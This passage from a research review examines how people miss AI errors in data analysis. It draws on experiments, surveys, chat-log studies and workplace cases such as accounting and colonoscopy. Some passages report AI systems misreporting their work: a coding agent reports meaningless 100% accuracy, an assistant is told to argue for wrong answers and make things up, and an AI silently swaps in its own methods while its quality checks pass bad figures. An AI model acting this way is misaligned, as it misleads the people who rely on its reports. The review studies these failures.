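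Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know it was. Someone who has found chatbots mostly reliable could reasonably expect one to know more than she does about a film she has never seen. In the unpaid conditions, participants also had little reason to decline to answer, because a wrong answer carried no greater penalty.

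Participants also had only their own memories to check the AI's answer against, like the shop's owner when she has only the summary. The drop in correct answers is still hard to dismiss, because people without AI got more questions right while attempting fewer. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

### Paying people to be careful

Researchers often test whether people miss errors because they have no reason to care. In three of the film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In one of these experiments, which showed a reminder of the stakes with every question, the AI group consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%, and the share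 they got right rose from 11% to 16%.

They still did much worse than people without AI who had the same stakes. The last column below shows the payment rule applied to the average results.

| With payment and reminders | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 32% | 41% | Lost 3 cents |
| With AI | 16% | 76% | 8% | Lost 36 cents |

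In the last experiment, where the AI's answers appeared automatically, payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% for people with AI and made no difference for people without it. (One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but its figures are clear.) This suggests some people could do better than the AI once they had a reason to try, although most still gave the AI's wrong answers.

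In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and an entry in a 20-dollar lottery for each puzzle they solved. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who had neither payment nor feedback.

Each participant faced one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. Payment and feedback helped people on that puzzle too, so their benefit may not come only from reducing over-reliance.

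| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that the harm from a chatbot's wrong answers was any smaller. One puzzle per person gives only a rough baseline, and the increase in the difference could be due to chance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

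All these sums are small, as were the gift cards that LaCour and colleagues offered to people with a faulty calculator. An analyst who could lose her job over a wrong figure has a much stronger reason to check. The experiment with BCG consultants came closest to testing such stakes, because strong performers earned a mention to their supervisors and the weakest 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonuses. The consultants still did worse with GPT-4 than without it.

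### Finding out that the AI was wrong

Feedback on its own can make a large difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average).

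Some students had this conversation, and others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many students in the conversation groups gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

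Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust an assistant that gave wrong ones. Students who didn't see them showed no reliable sign of learning this after four wrong answers in a row, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. An analyst who delegates a calculation is usually in the second group's position when an error gives no visible sign, and she may hear about it from a customer months later or not at all.

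The 67% figure should worry people who rely on very accurate AI. Feedback had shown these students that the assistant was right four times out of four, and two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer when it disagreed. Their trust was sensible for most purposes, but it left them poorly prepared for the one case in which they knew better.

Explanations made the assistant more persuasive. Across all conditions, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint. Jones and colleagues had told the model to persuade as effectively as it could and allowed it to make things up, so an ordinary AI that explains its analysis would probably mislead fewer people. In a fourth experiment, human advisers were also persuasive, succeeding 65% of the time compared with 83% for the AI.

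In the first two experiments, each student first discussed a question they had felt sure about. When the assistant disagreed with them on it, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. This is a reason to expect an analyst who knows her data to resist a wrong result better than one who doesn't.

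Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers also improved after seeing their results between two rounds of tasks. Across the six tasks, they fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, as may learning that the tasks contained hidden errors. One participant, who had failed a task after thinking it was fine, said "there might be a trap".

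A visible failure may also have made the programmers more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous program had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came between the failed program and the one with the silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If seeing a failure made them more alert and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%, so some of the drop is probably chance. Even if the benefit is real, it would help an analyst only when a silent error happened to follow soon after a visible one.

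### Comparing people who do an analysis with people who review it

Three of these six studies had a group that worked without AI, but they compared the groups' final answers. Consultants who analysed the brands without AI, for example, never saw GPT-4's wrong recommendation, so they had no chance to catch it. None of the six studies randomly assigned people either to do an analysis or to review the same analysis, and then compared how many errors each group caught.

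In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, every student answered each question alone before hearing from the assistant, yet many still gave up correct answers. No group heard from the assistant first, so it is unclear whether answering alone first made students less likely to do this.

People who do an analysis and people who review one don't naturally face the same errors, which makes a fair comparison hard to design. For errors in the data, researchers could solve this by planting the same errors in both groups' files. One group would calculate the shop's average from a file in which two blanks had become zeros. The other would get the same file along with the AI's answer of 32.80. Both groups would report anything that looked wrong.

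That wouldn't work for errors in the method, such as testing only one price. Someone who does the pricing analysis herself never sees the AI's mistake, though she may make one of her own. Researchers could instead give everyone an hour. Half would spend 40 minutes on their own analysis and 20 reviewing the AI's, and the rest would spend the full hour reviewing. If the first group caught more of the AI's errors, they would have learned something from doing the analysis that the others didn't learn from 40 more minutes of review.

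Both versions would also need some correct analyses, to measure false alarms, and a realistic number of wrong ones. Errors are far more common in the existing experiments than in most work with a good AI. Two-thirds of the programs that Dissanayake and colleagues used were defective at first, about half of Shaw and Nave's chatbot answers were wrong, and every analysis in Virk and Liu's surveys had a flaw. People who recognise many errors may become more suspicious than an analyst whose AI has been right all month, so catch rates could be lower at work than in these experiments.

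Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones would take too much time. If an AI made errors in 2% of its analyses, 100 people would have to review 50 analyses each to encounter an average of one error per person. At half an hour per review, it would take 2,500 hours to observe about 100 chances to catch an error.

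## Observing people as they analyse data with AI

Rare errors are hard to study, but researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a task on which the AI nearly always makes the same serious mistake and watching closely what each person does. Ma and colleagues did this with 20 professionals at a large technology company. They recorded how much each person delegated, how well that person understood the result, and whether the result was sound. Most of the experiments measured only one or two of these, so this study is the best evidence of how the three are related in the same people.

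### Predicting who will leave without a record of who left

The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They thought aloud as they worked with a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had previously set the same task for people applying for data-science jobs, who had several days but no AI.

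The data described how employees spent their working week, such as their hours in meetings and on email, but not which employees had left. Participants were told this in the instructions and asked to create or simulate the missing column. When Ma and colleagues tried out the task, they found that an agent given only the instructions would invent the column in a way that made the model's accuracy meaningless, a mistake called label leakage.

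The label is the answer that a model learns to predict, in this case whether an employee left. Suppose a company has six employees and a file of their weekly hours. The agent has no record of who left, so it assumes that overworked people leave. It adds up each person's evening and meeting hours and labels anyone whose total is above 30 as having left.

| Employee | Evening hours | Meeting hours | Total | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
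|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 25 | 37 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 3 | 12 | 15 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Chloe | 9 | 24 | 33 | Left | Left | Left |
| Dev | 2 | 20 | 22 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Eva | 11 | 10 | 21 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Finn | 5 | 8 | 13 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The agent then trains a model to predict the label from the evening and meeting hours. The model only has to learn the agent's own rule, so it gets all six labels right, and the agent reports an accuracy of 100%. But the last column of the table, which shows what really happened, isn't in the file. Compared with that column, the model is right about Chloe, Dev and Finn and wrong about the other three, which is no better than chance.

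Analysts usually check a model by testing it on rows they kept back, but that doesn't help here because the labels in those rows come from the same rule. Deleting the column of totals doesn't help either, because the model can still use the two columns the totals were calculated from. The agent could instead make the label from March's hours and predict it from February's. That would fairly test whether February's hours forecast March's, but it wouldn't reveal who leaves. For that, the company needs records of people who actually left. Until it has them, an invented label can demonstrate how the model would run, as long as the write-up warns that the accuracy doesn't apply to real employees.

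Label leakage is a silent error because the code runs, the test succeeds and the accuracy looks excellent. Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text) contained leakage. None of those 11 noticed. The AI that Ma and colleagues used to help with the marking sometimes missed it too, so the human markers had to correct its scores.

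A participant could have caught the error by asking how the agent had made the label. She could also have doubted that meeting hours predict resignations with more than 90% accuracy, which is about the accuracy reported for these models when the agent worked from the instructions alone.

### What people finished and what they understood

Ma and colleagues scored each notebook for completeness, such as whether it had working code and example predictions. They scored its validity separately, including whether the label was plausible and whether the model avoided leakage. They measured understanding by whether participants could say what model they had built, what its label consisted of, which columns it used, whether the data recorded who had left, and whether the model had leakage.

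Two researchers also rated how hands-on each person had been, on a five-level scale. People who were more hands-on tended to understand more (a correlation of +0.73, where +1 is a perfect match) but had less complete notebooks (−0.59). How people began the task greatly affected how much they finished.

| How the participant planned the work | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
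|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

Two designers completed the whole notebook but understood none of it. One of them sent the agent only two messages, first giving it the entire task and asking for a plan, then listing the required outputs and asking whether the prototype included them. A data scientist, by contrast, scored 100% on understanding but completed only an eighth of the notebook. He said that working through the data himself would have made the agent's output less overwhelming, because "I would immediately know what I need to look at".

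Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts, based on self-reported experience and skill in data science. The experts averaged 51% on understanding and the novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts who understood little had been very hands-off. One, who said "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," gave the work to three subagents (agents directed by another agent) and chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning. The subagents took longer than he expected, and he ran out of time before he could review the result.

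One of the questions was about the data itself. Three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices could not say whether the dataset recorded who had left. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring familiarity with the data, but it is only a rough measure. The answer was in the instructions, so some people may have got it wrong because they pasted the instructions without reading them carefully, rather than because they had skipped the data.

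Participants who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their notebooks afterwards, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Some participants asked the AI to check its own work. A software engineer had agents criticise each other, and one of the two designers asked the AI to check that no required outputs were missing. Both participants' notebooks were complete but contained leakage, which the designer's request did not cover.

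Reading everything didn't guarantee a sound result either. Another designer, who trusted AI less than anyone else in the study, said "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues" and carried on reading. Her notebook scored 38% for validity. She didn't know enough to recognise what was wrong with the evidence she read, and she said she was uncomfortable having to rely on the AI's judgement.

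### Did being hands-on make the difference?

The participants chose how much to delegate, so the correlation of +0.73 doesn't show that delegating made them understand less. Four of the five people who began by exploring the data were experts, who might have understood the model better however they worked. Three experts delegated heavily and scored zero, which suggests that expertise isn't the whole explanation, but three people is a very small sample.

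The scoring may also have strengthened the correlation. Ma and colleagues did not mark people down for failing to explain a stage they hadn't reached, so someone who built less had less to explain. They also used the same think-aloud recordings to judge involvement and understanding, so a participant who talked through every decision could have seemed more involved and better informed than a quiet one who did the same work.

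The short time limit probably explains much of the gap in completeness. If participants had been given several days, as job applicants were, the hands-on ones could have finished their notebooks and the hands-off ones could have gone back to study theirs. But some real deadlines are just as tight, and a manager who needed a prototype in half an hour would have received almost nothing from the most careful participants.

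The evidence is weakest for a link between understanding and errors. The seven people with the best understanding produced notebooks that were 62% valid on average, compared with 51% for the other eleven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leakage affected four of the six models that experts trained and seven of the nine that novices trained. The study doesn't establish that understanding reduces errors, though with so few notebooks it could have missed a real benefit.

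Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed that they had noticed leakage or deliberately avoided it. Two novices also trained models without leakage, but neither showed any sign of knowing about the risk. Someone who avoids leakage unknowingly may not avoid it next time, which is a reason to measure understanding even when the work is correct.

Every participant had the agent, so the study can't show how many people would have made the same mistake by hand. Some probably would have, because inventing a label from the available columns is an obvious first idea. But someone who receives a finished notebook may not know that the label is invented, as she would if she had written the rule herself.

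In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observed eight novice machine-learning engineers as they used ChatGPT to fix a faulty program. The researchers say such help might harm later learning, but the study can't test that because it had only eight participants, all of whom had ChatGPT.

Bainbridge's point about successors applies here too, since Ma and colleagues' data scientists had all been in their jobs for at least three years. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on data-science practice, raises a similar concern that junior analysts can now produce a working database query without understanding how the data are organised or sensing when the result may be misleading. It cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as support, but that experiment was a single session and can't show what happens over a career.

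### Errors in the text and errors behind it

After the main task, participants reviewed two pieces of AI work without AI help. They edited a plan for analysing how employees had adopted Microsoft's Copilot assistant, then wrote a critique of a notebook containing such an analysis. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects, five in both documents and three only in the notebook.

| Planted defect | Raised in the plan (of 20) | Raised in the notebook | Raised in either |
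|---|---|---|---|
| Left out everyone who had not used Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Used only one measure of take-up | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Treated a correlation above 0.3 as proof enough | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Chose a bar chart of correlations to show managers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Drew the chart on a scale that made tiny correlations look large | – | 3 | 3 |
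| Described steps that the code did not carry out | – | 0 | 0 |
| Never stated that the correlations were close to zero | – | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the participants raised each of the first three defects. The first five were all stated, so a careful reader could object to them from the text alone. Finding the last three required comparing a claim with the evidence behind it, which almost nobody did.

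The last defect was the most serious. The notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, so use of Copilot had practically no relationship with how much people met or emailed. The text below explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant, but never gave the actual finding. A manager who read only the text could have concluded that Copilot reduced meetings. None of the 20 reviewers objected, although all of them could see the correlations.

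The combined counts (51% against 5%) exaggerate the contrast, however, because participants had two chances to raise the first five defects and only one to raise the last three. In the notebook alone, they raised 28% of the first five on average and 5% of the last three, which is still a large gap. The fair figure for the first five is probably between 28% and 51%, since people who had already corrected a defect in the plan may not have bothered to mention it again.

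Participants may also have noticed defects that they didn't mention. They had half an hour for both documents, and they wrote their critique as instructions for the AI's next attempt. Someone might have seen that the code selected three columns and never used them, but decided that this wasn't worth a sentence. It is harder to believe that anyone noticed the missing main result and didn't mention it.

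The participants in these exercises had not helped to produce the work they reviewed, and they had no AI to help them review it. Delegating this particular analysis therefore can't explain why they had difficulty comparing claims with evidence. People may have the same difficulty whenever they read a tidy document under time pressure, whoever wrote it.

### Moving between the procedure and the data

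Some reviewers compare an analysis with its data, particularly when the data are easy to access. Ken Gu and colleagues watched 22 people with experience of data analysis do this in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* The analyses came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a 2023 system that wrote and ran code. Participants saw its explanation and code beside the original data, the intermediate tables and the final result. They had to decide whether it had correctly answered a question from an imaginary intern.

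Gu and colleagues recorded 52 of these reviews. Analysts began with the procedure in 41 of them. In 17 of the 31 cases where analysts suspected a problem but hadn't confirmed it, they focused next on the data, usually after looking at the procedure. In one task, the AI was asked to list the five top-rated Nivea products but left out everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". One participant suspected this omission and filtered the original table to see which products it contained.

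Many successful checks started from an idea of what the answer should look like, and some did not require reading the code. One participant thought 2,800 flights sounded like too many for a day. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A third checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100.

Participants who wanted to follow the code didn't always need to know the language. One had never used Python, but worked out how they would answer the question in the database language SQL and compared those steps with the AI's. People who understand a method can therefore use that knowledge to review work done with an unfamiliar tool. Other participants were unsure about the results because they understood the code poorly.

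Expectations can also mislead people if they come from the AI. In a task about returned orders, the AI counted the units customers had sent back instead of the different products. One participant looked through the original data but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result matched that expectation, so the participant accepted it. Another participant first doubted a table of flights, then became more confident after comparing the data with the AI's explanation and code. Both checked more than one source, which would normally count as careful work.

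Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI clearly stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was assuming a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column held only a marker, and two participants spotted the misreading. The researchers didn't deliberately vary whether the AI stated its assumptions, so the tasks where it did may also have been easier.

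The study's counts show the minimum number of errors people missed, although it wasn't designed to measure how often people catch errors. Analysts noticed no issue in 18 of the 52 reviews, but only 13 reviews were of correct analyses, so they noticed nothing in at least five of the 39 reviews of flawed work. The true number of misses is probably higher, because some of the issues they raised may have been unrelated to the real error.

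The conditions were good for reviewing the AI's work because a practice task had shown participants that the AI could be wrong, and the researchers had prepared the tables and answered questions about the data. But the participants were unfamiliar with the dataset, as they had not collected the data or chosen the question. People with long experience of handling data were more inclined to start with the tables. An analyst who knows her own data well might do the same and need less help from the AI's explanation.

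### What people say they lose

People often complain about the effort of checking when they describe working with AI. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had 15 spreadsheet users bring their own problems to Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a researcher typing the questions. The title comes from a participant who compared the chatbot to the rubber duck some programmers talk to when they are stuck, because explaining a problem aloud can help solve it.

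One participant felt burdened by always having to read every line of the answers. Another tried to verify everything but said this wasn't always feasible. A third found it difficult to check answers about subjects they didn't understand well, which is when checking is most needed. The participant who liked the rubber duck said checking the chatbot's references might take longer than finding sources without it. This participant would accept an answer that "sounded right" unless it really needed to be correct.

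One participant also reported discovering a simpler way to make a bar chart, and another reported learning an unfamiliar formula. These are gains in method understanding, though Drosos and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the new skills later.

Drosos and colleagues did not identify losing touch with the data as a main problem, probably because most participants still worked with the data directly. They described their columns to the chatbot, received formulas or instructions, and would then have had to apply these themselves. One participant wished to upload a whole dataset and "have it go". Today's agents allow that, so people who use them may lose touch with the data in ways these participants didn't.

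The complaint does appear in a study of product managers who had an AI tool read the source material for them. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Yun, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 managers a tool built on GPT-4, 12 interview transcripts and 132 critical reviews of the note-taking app Notion. The managers had 25 minutes to propose six improvements to the app and choose the best three. The tool could group complaints, count them over time, summarise each interview and answer questions with links to the sources.

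Most of the managers found the tool useful, especially for getting a first impression of a lot of text. But one said managers "cannot fully understand the issue" without reading the original text. Another said that customers' own words convey feelings that a summary leaves out. A third felt no connection with the notes the tool had generated. A fourth felt "blocked" after seeing the tool's main themes and was unsure how to look deeper.

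Seven of the 16 managers said that in their ordinary work they began by reading their notes or the transcripts. Many of them wanted to know the raw material first, and one explained that this made it possible to check the AI afterwards. This is the clearest explanation in these studies of why knowing the data might help people catch errors. But it is only the managers' opinion, because Yun and colleagues did not measure whether those who read first caught more errors. The material was also text, so their opinion may not apply to a large table of numbers.

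Some of this loss predates AI. One manager relied on a spreadsheet of customers' complaints without knowing where the complaints came from or how anyone had analysed them. An AI summary with links to the reviews would bring that manager closer to the data than the spreadsheet did.

People's accounts of their own habits also need checking. Ma and colleagues asked participants beforehand how much human involvement AI needed in their typical work, then rated how involved they actually were on the same five-level scale. The novices' answers were about one level too high on average. Seven of the twelve overestimated their involvement and none underestimated it, while the experts' errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users about times they had accepted AI output without careful evaluation, but people can describe only the lapses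 they noticed and remember.

The mismatch may arise partly because the question was about usual work and the task was unfamiliar. One data scientist said he now looked at summaries instead of code and its outputs in his daily work, but would start more manually with a dataset he didn't know. If other analysts do the same, a study that gives people new data will make them look more careful than they are with the files they handle every week.

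## Surveys, usage records and reported errors at work

Researchers can survey people about how they handle their everyday files, or read the conversation records that AI tools keep. Both methods cover far more people and tasks than anyone could watch in a laboratory. But nobody has a list of the errors that people missed in ordinary work, whereas researchers who plant errors in an experiment know where they are.

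### What workers say about checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants each described about three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples, and reported thinking critically in 555 of these (59%).

For each task, people also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows how a rating one point higher was associated with their answers, other things being equal. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 60% chance of a yes means odds of 1.5. The last column applies the estimates to a hypothetical worker who starts with a 60% chance of answering yes.

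| Rating one point higher | Odds of reporting critical thinking | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that AI can do the task | × 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | × 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | × 1.36 | 67% |

The first result is by far the strongest statistically. People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once Lee and colleagues accounted for these ratings, so the trust that seems to matter is trust in AI for the task at hand.

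People may trust AI most on the tasks it does best, where checking is least worth the time, so the survey doesn't establish that trust makes people careless. One participant saw no need for critical thinking when asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional. Others assumed that AI output would accurately reflect the data sources it referred to. A shop owner who assumed this could accept an average of 32.80 without checking it. The survey can't distinguish sensible trust from over-reliance because it has no record of which outputs were right.

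Lee and colleagues counted a wide range of activities as critical thinking, including setting a goal, rewording a request and adjusting the tone of an email, so the 59% also doesn't measure how often people check the output. When people described in their own words what they had done, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with other sources or with what they already knew, though more may have done so without mentioning it.

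Self-reports can't reveal errors that people missed. Someone who looked over the 32.80 and accepted it would truthfully say she had checked it. People may also overstate their part in the work, as most of the novices did in the study by Ma and colleagues. Their reports of effort are hard to interpret too. In 55% of the examples, people said evaluating took less effort with AI, which could mean that AI made evaluation easier or that they did less of it.

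People probably know more about why they don't check. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who could lose the job for missing a daily quota. Fifty-eight had trouble checking the answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. One person who wrote marketing campaigns left checking to another part of the team. More time might help the sales representative, but it would do little for someone who can't tell whether the mathematics is right.

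Most participants (72%) were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. They described tools from early 2025 or before, so the survey provides little evidence about how people review a whole analysis from a current agent.

### What people write in the chat

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used AI to check 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, for 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal or questioning Claude's reasoning. The study used conversations from one week in January 2026 (a footnote says 2025) rather than people's memories of using AI. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

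| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Gave examples | +13.4 points |
| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but questioned Claude's reasoning less. Longer exchanges don't explain this. Across the whole sample, people who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't. Conversations with artifacts included more refining, so they should have included more questioning too.

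The differences are in percentage points, so their importance depends on the starting rate. If 10% of users normally questioned Claude's reasoning, a drop of 3.1 points would reduce that group by almost a third. If 50% normally did, the same drop would reduce it by about one-sixteenth.

Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished. It also points out that some artifacts, such as a screen layout, contain few facts to check, and that people may check their work outside the chat. This last possibility seriously limits how well the result applies to data analysis, because an owner who opens the file of orders and sorts the column has made one of the best checks available without leaving a trace in the chat. The records therefore support the claim that people question finished work less in the chat, but not that they check it less.

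Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the sample also leaves out people who delegated a whole analysis and accepted the first result. These people are the most at risk of passing on a silent error. Anthropic also didn't determine which artifacts contained errors, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors users caught.

### An accounting firm that forgot a calculation

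A week of conversations is too short to show how people's skills change over years. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstruct nine years at a Northern European accounting firm they call AccComp. Its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, which lose value each year.

The work is difficult because the accounts and the tax return can record an asset's loss of value differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for 100,000 euros. The client writes off 10,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules allow it to deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. In the first year the tax deduction is 25,000, a gap of 15,000. In the second it is 18,750, and the total gap grows to 23,750. Someone has to record the gap and carry it forward. Otherwise each year's figures may look reasonable even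 though the books and the tax records no longer reconcile.

In 2008, AccComp adopted software that calculated depreciation, produced reports that looked like the official tax form, and received updates when the law changed. Errors had been common before then, but afterwards the tax agency rarely had questions. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

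The accountants gradually stopped examining the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax agency asked a question, one of them pasted in the answer the software suggested. The software could show the reasoning behind its figures, but they seldom looked. AccComp had assigned one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, one of whom remembered often not paying attention.

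In 2015, managers decided to move everything to a single accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old software. The accountant with the outside training left soon afterwards, and the rest had to do the work in Excel.

Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the gaps between the accounts and the tax figures, because the accountants hadn't known that the software used to record them. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the gaps and produced correct reports.

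The accountants then retaught themselves the task by working backwards from old records, studying the tax rules and writing manuals. Managers also made outside training compulsory. By the middle of 2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

This is much what Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, except that the accountants made the errors themselves. While the software was running, AccComp seems to have sent out better figures than before. The case is therefore good evidence that people can lose their understanding of a method, but weak evidence that they miss a tool's errors, since this tool apparently made few. It followed fixed rules that specialists kept up to date. If a firm used an AI that made errors without warning, it would need its accountants' skills while the tool was still in use, not only after its removal.

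Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. But the experienced accountant also felt unsure how to do the task by hand, so lack of early practice can't be the whole explanation.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this history on 25 interviews with 16 people, all conducted after AccComp had dropped the software. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills beforehand. The researchers focused on the firm's fixed-asset work because the loss had already come to light, so the case can't show how common such losses are. It also isn't clear that AccComp was worse off overall, since seven years of saved work may have been worth more than a painful year or two of relearning.

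### Doctors working without their AI

Medicine offers a more direct measure of unaided skill, because clinics record what doctors find. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reviewed the work of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, the doctors found adenomas, which can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In a three-month period afterwards, when they used AI only on some days, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI,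 points out that heavier workloads or tiredness could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect detection. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have redirected their attention to other parts of the examination. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier unaided rate, which would also fit a change in workload or patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identified no other direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided skills, and Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as generating a hypothesis.

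A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
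|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may never have depended on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall of about 5 points after AI, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI and afterwards were no worse than when they started. But well over a year passed between their first and last phases, so improvement with practice could have hidden some loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

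The two studies also differed in whether the doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. An analyst who delegates most files and occasionally does one by hand is in the Polish doctors' position. AccComp's accountants were more like the Norwegian doctors, except that they had gone seven years without practice.

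### Errors that came to light

In an account published by Boston University, a statistician described using AI to build a program during a summer internship at a pharmaceutical company. The program finds scientific papers and extracts summary statistics from them. The results looked good at first, but about an hour later a closer look revealed wrong statistics, missing results and mismatched paper identifiers, all of which had passed the AI's own quality control.

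The statistician then went through the code by hand and found that the AI had in places replaced established methods with its own approach, based on a web search, without flagging the change. The program worked only because the statistician read almost every line of the output and gave detailed instructions.

Even so, the statistician, who had no training in software engineering, couldn't properly review that part of the program. Colleagues and a manager, who were computational biologists, couldn't either, so they spot-checked the output instead of reviewing the code. But without AI, the statistician couldn't have built the program at all.

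This account comes from one person and doesn't include the number of errors or the time spent reading. The reader was also unusually well prepared, having been lead statistician on more than thirty cardiology studies. The statistician said that years of assembling datasets and verifying variables had "required my hours more than my judgment", but that work may have helped them notice the wrong statistics. They argue that students still need hands-on experience to recognise when an output doesn't make sense.

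The statistician found these errors by reading. At AccComp, wrong figures reached clients and the tax agency, who noticed the mismatches. Outsiders are more likely to discover an error when they have something to compare it with. A lawyer in Lee and colleagues' survey could look up the laws that ChatGPT had given him, and learned that it tends to invent information. If the shop's owner uses the 32.80 only to plan next month's stock, nobody outside the shop will compare it with the orders.

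Known errors are a biased sample of all errors, and even an accurate count of them does not give an error rate.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with an error | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that someone finds | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 10% | 50% |
| Errors that nobody finds | 90 | 10 |

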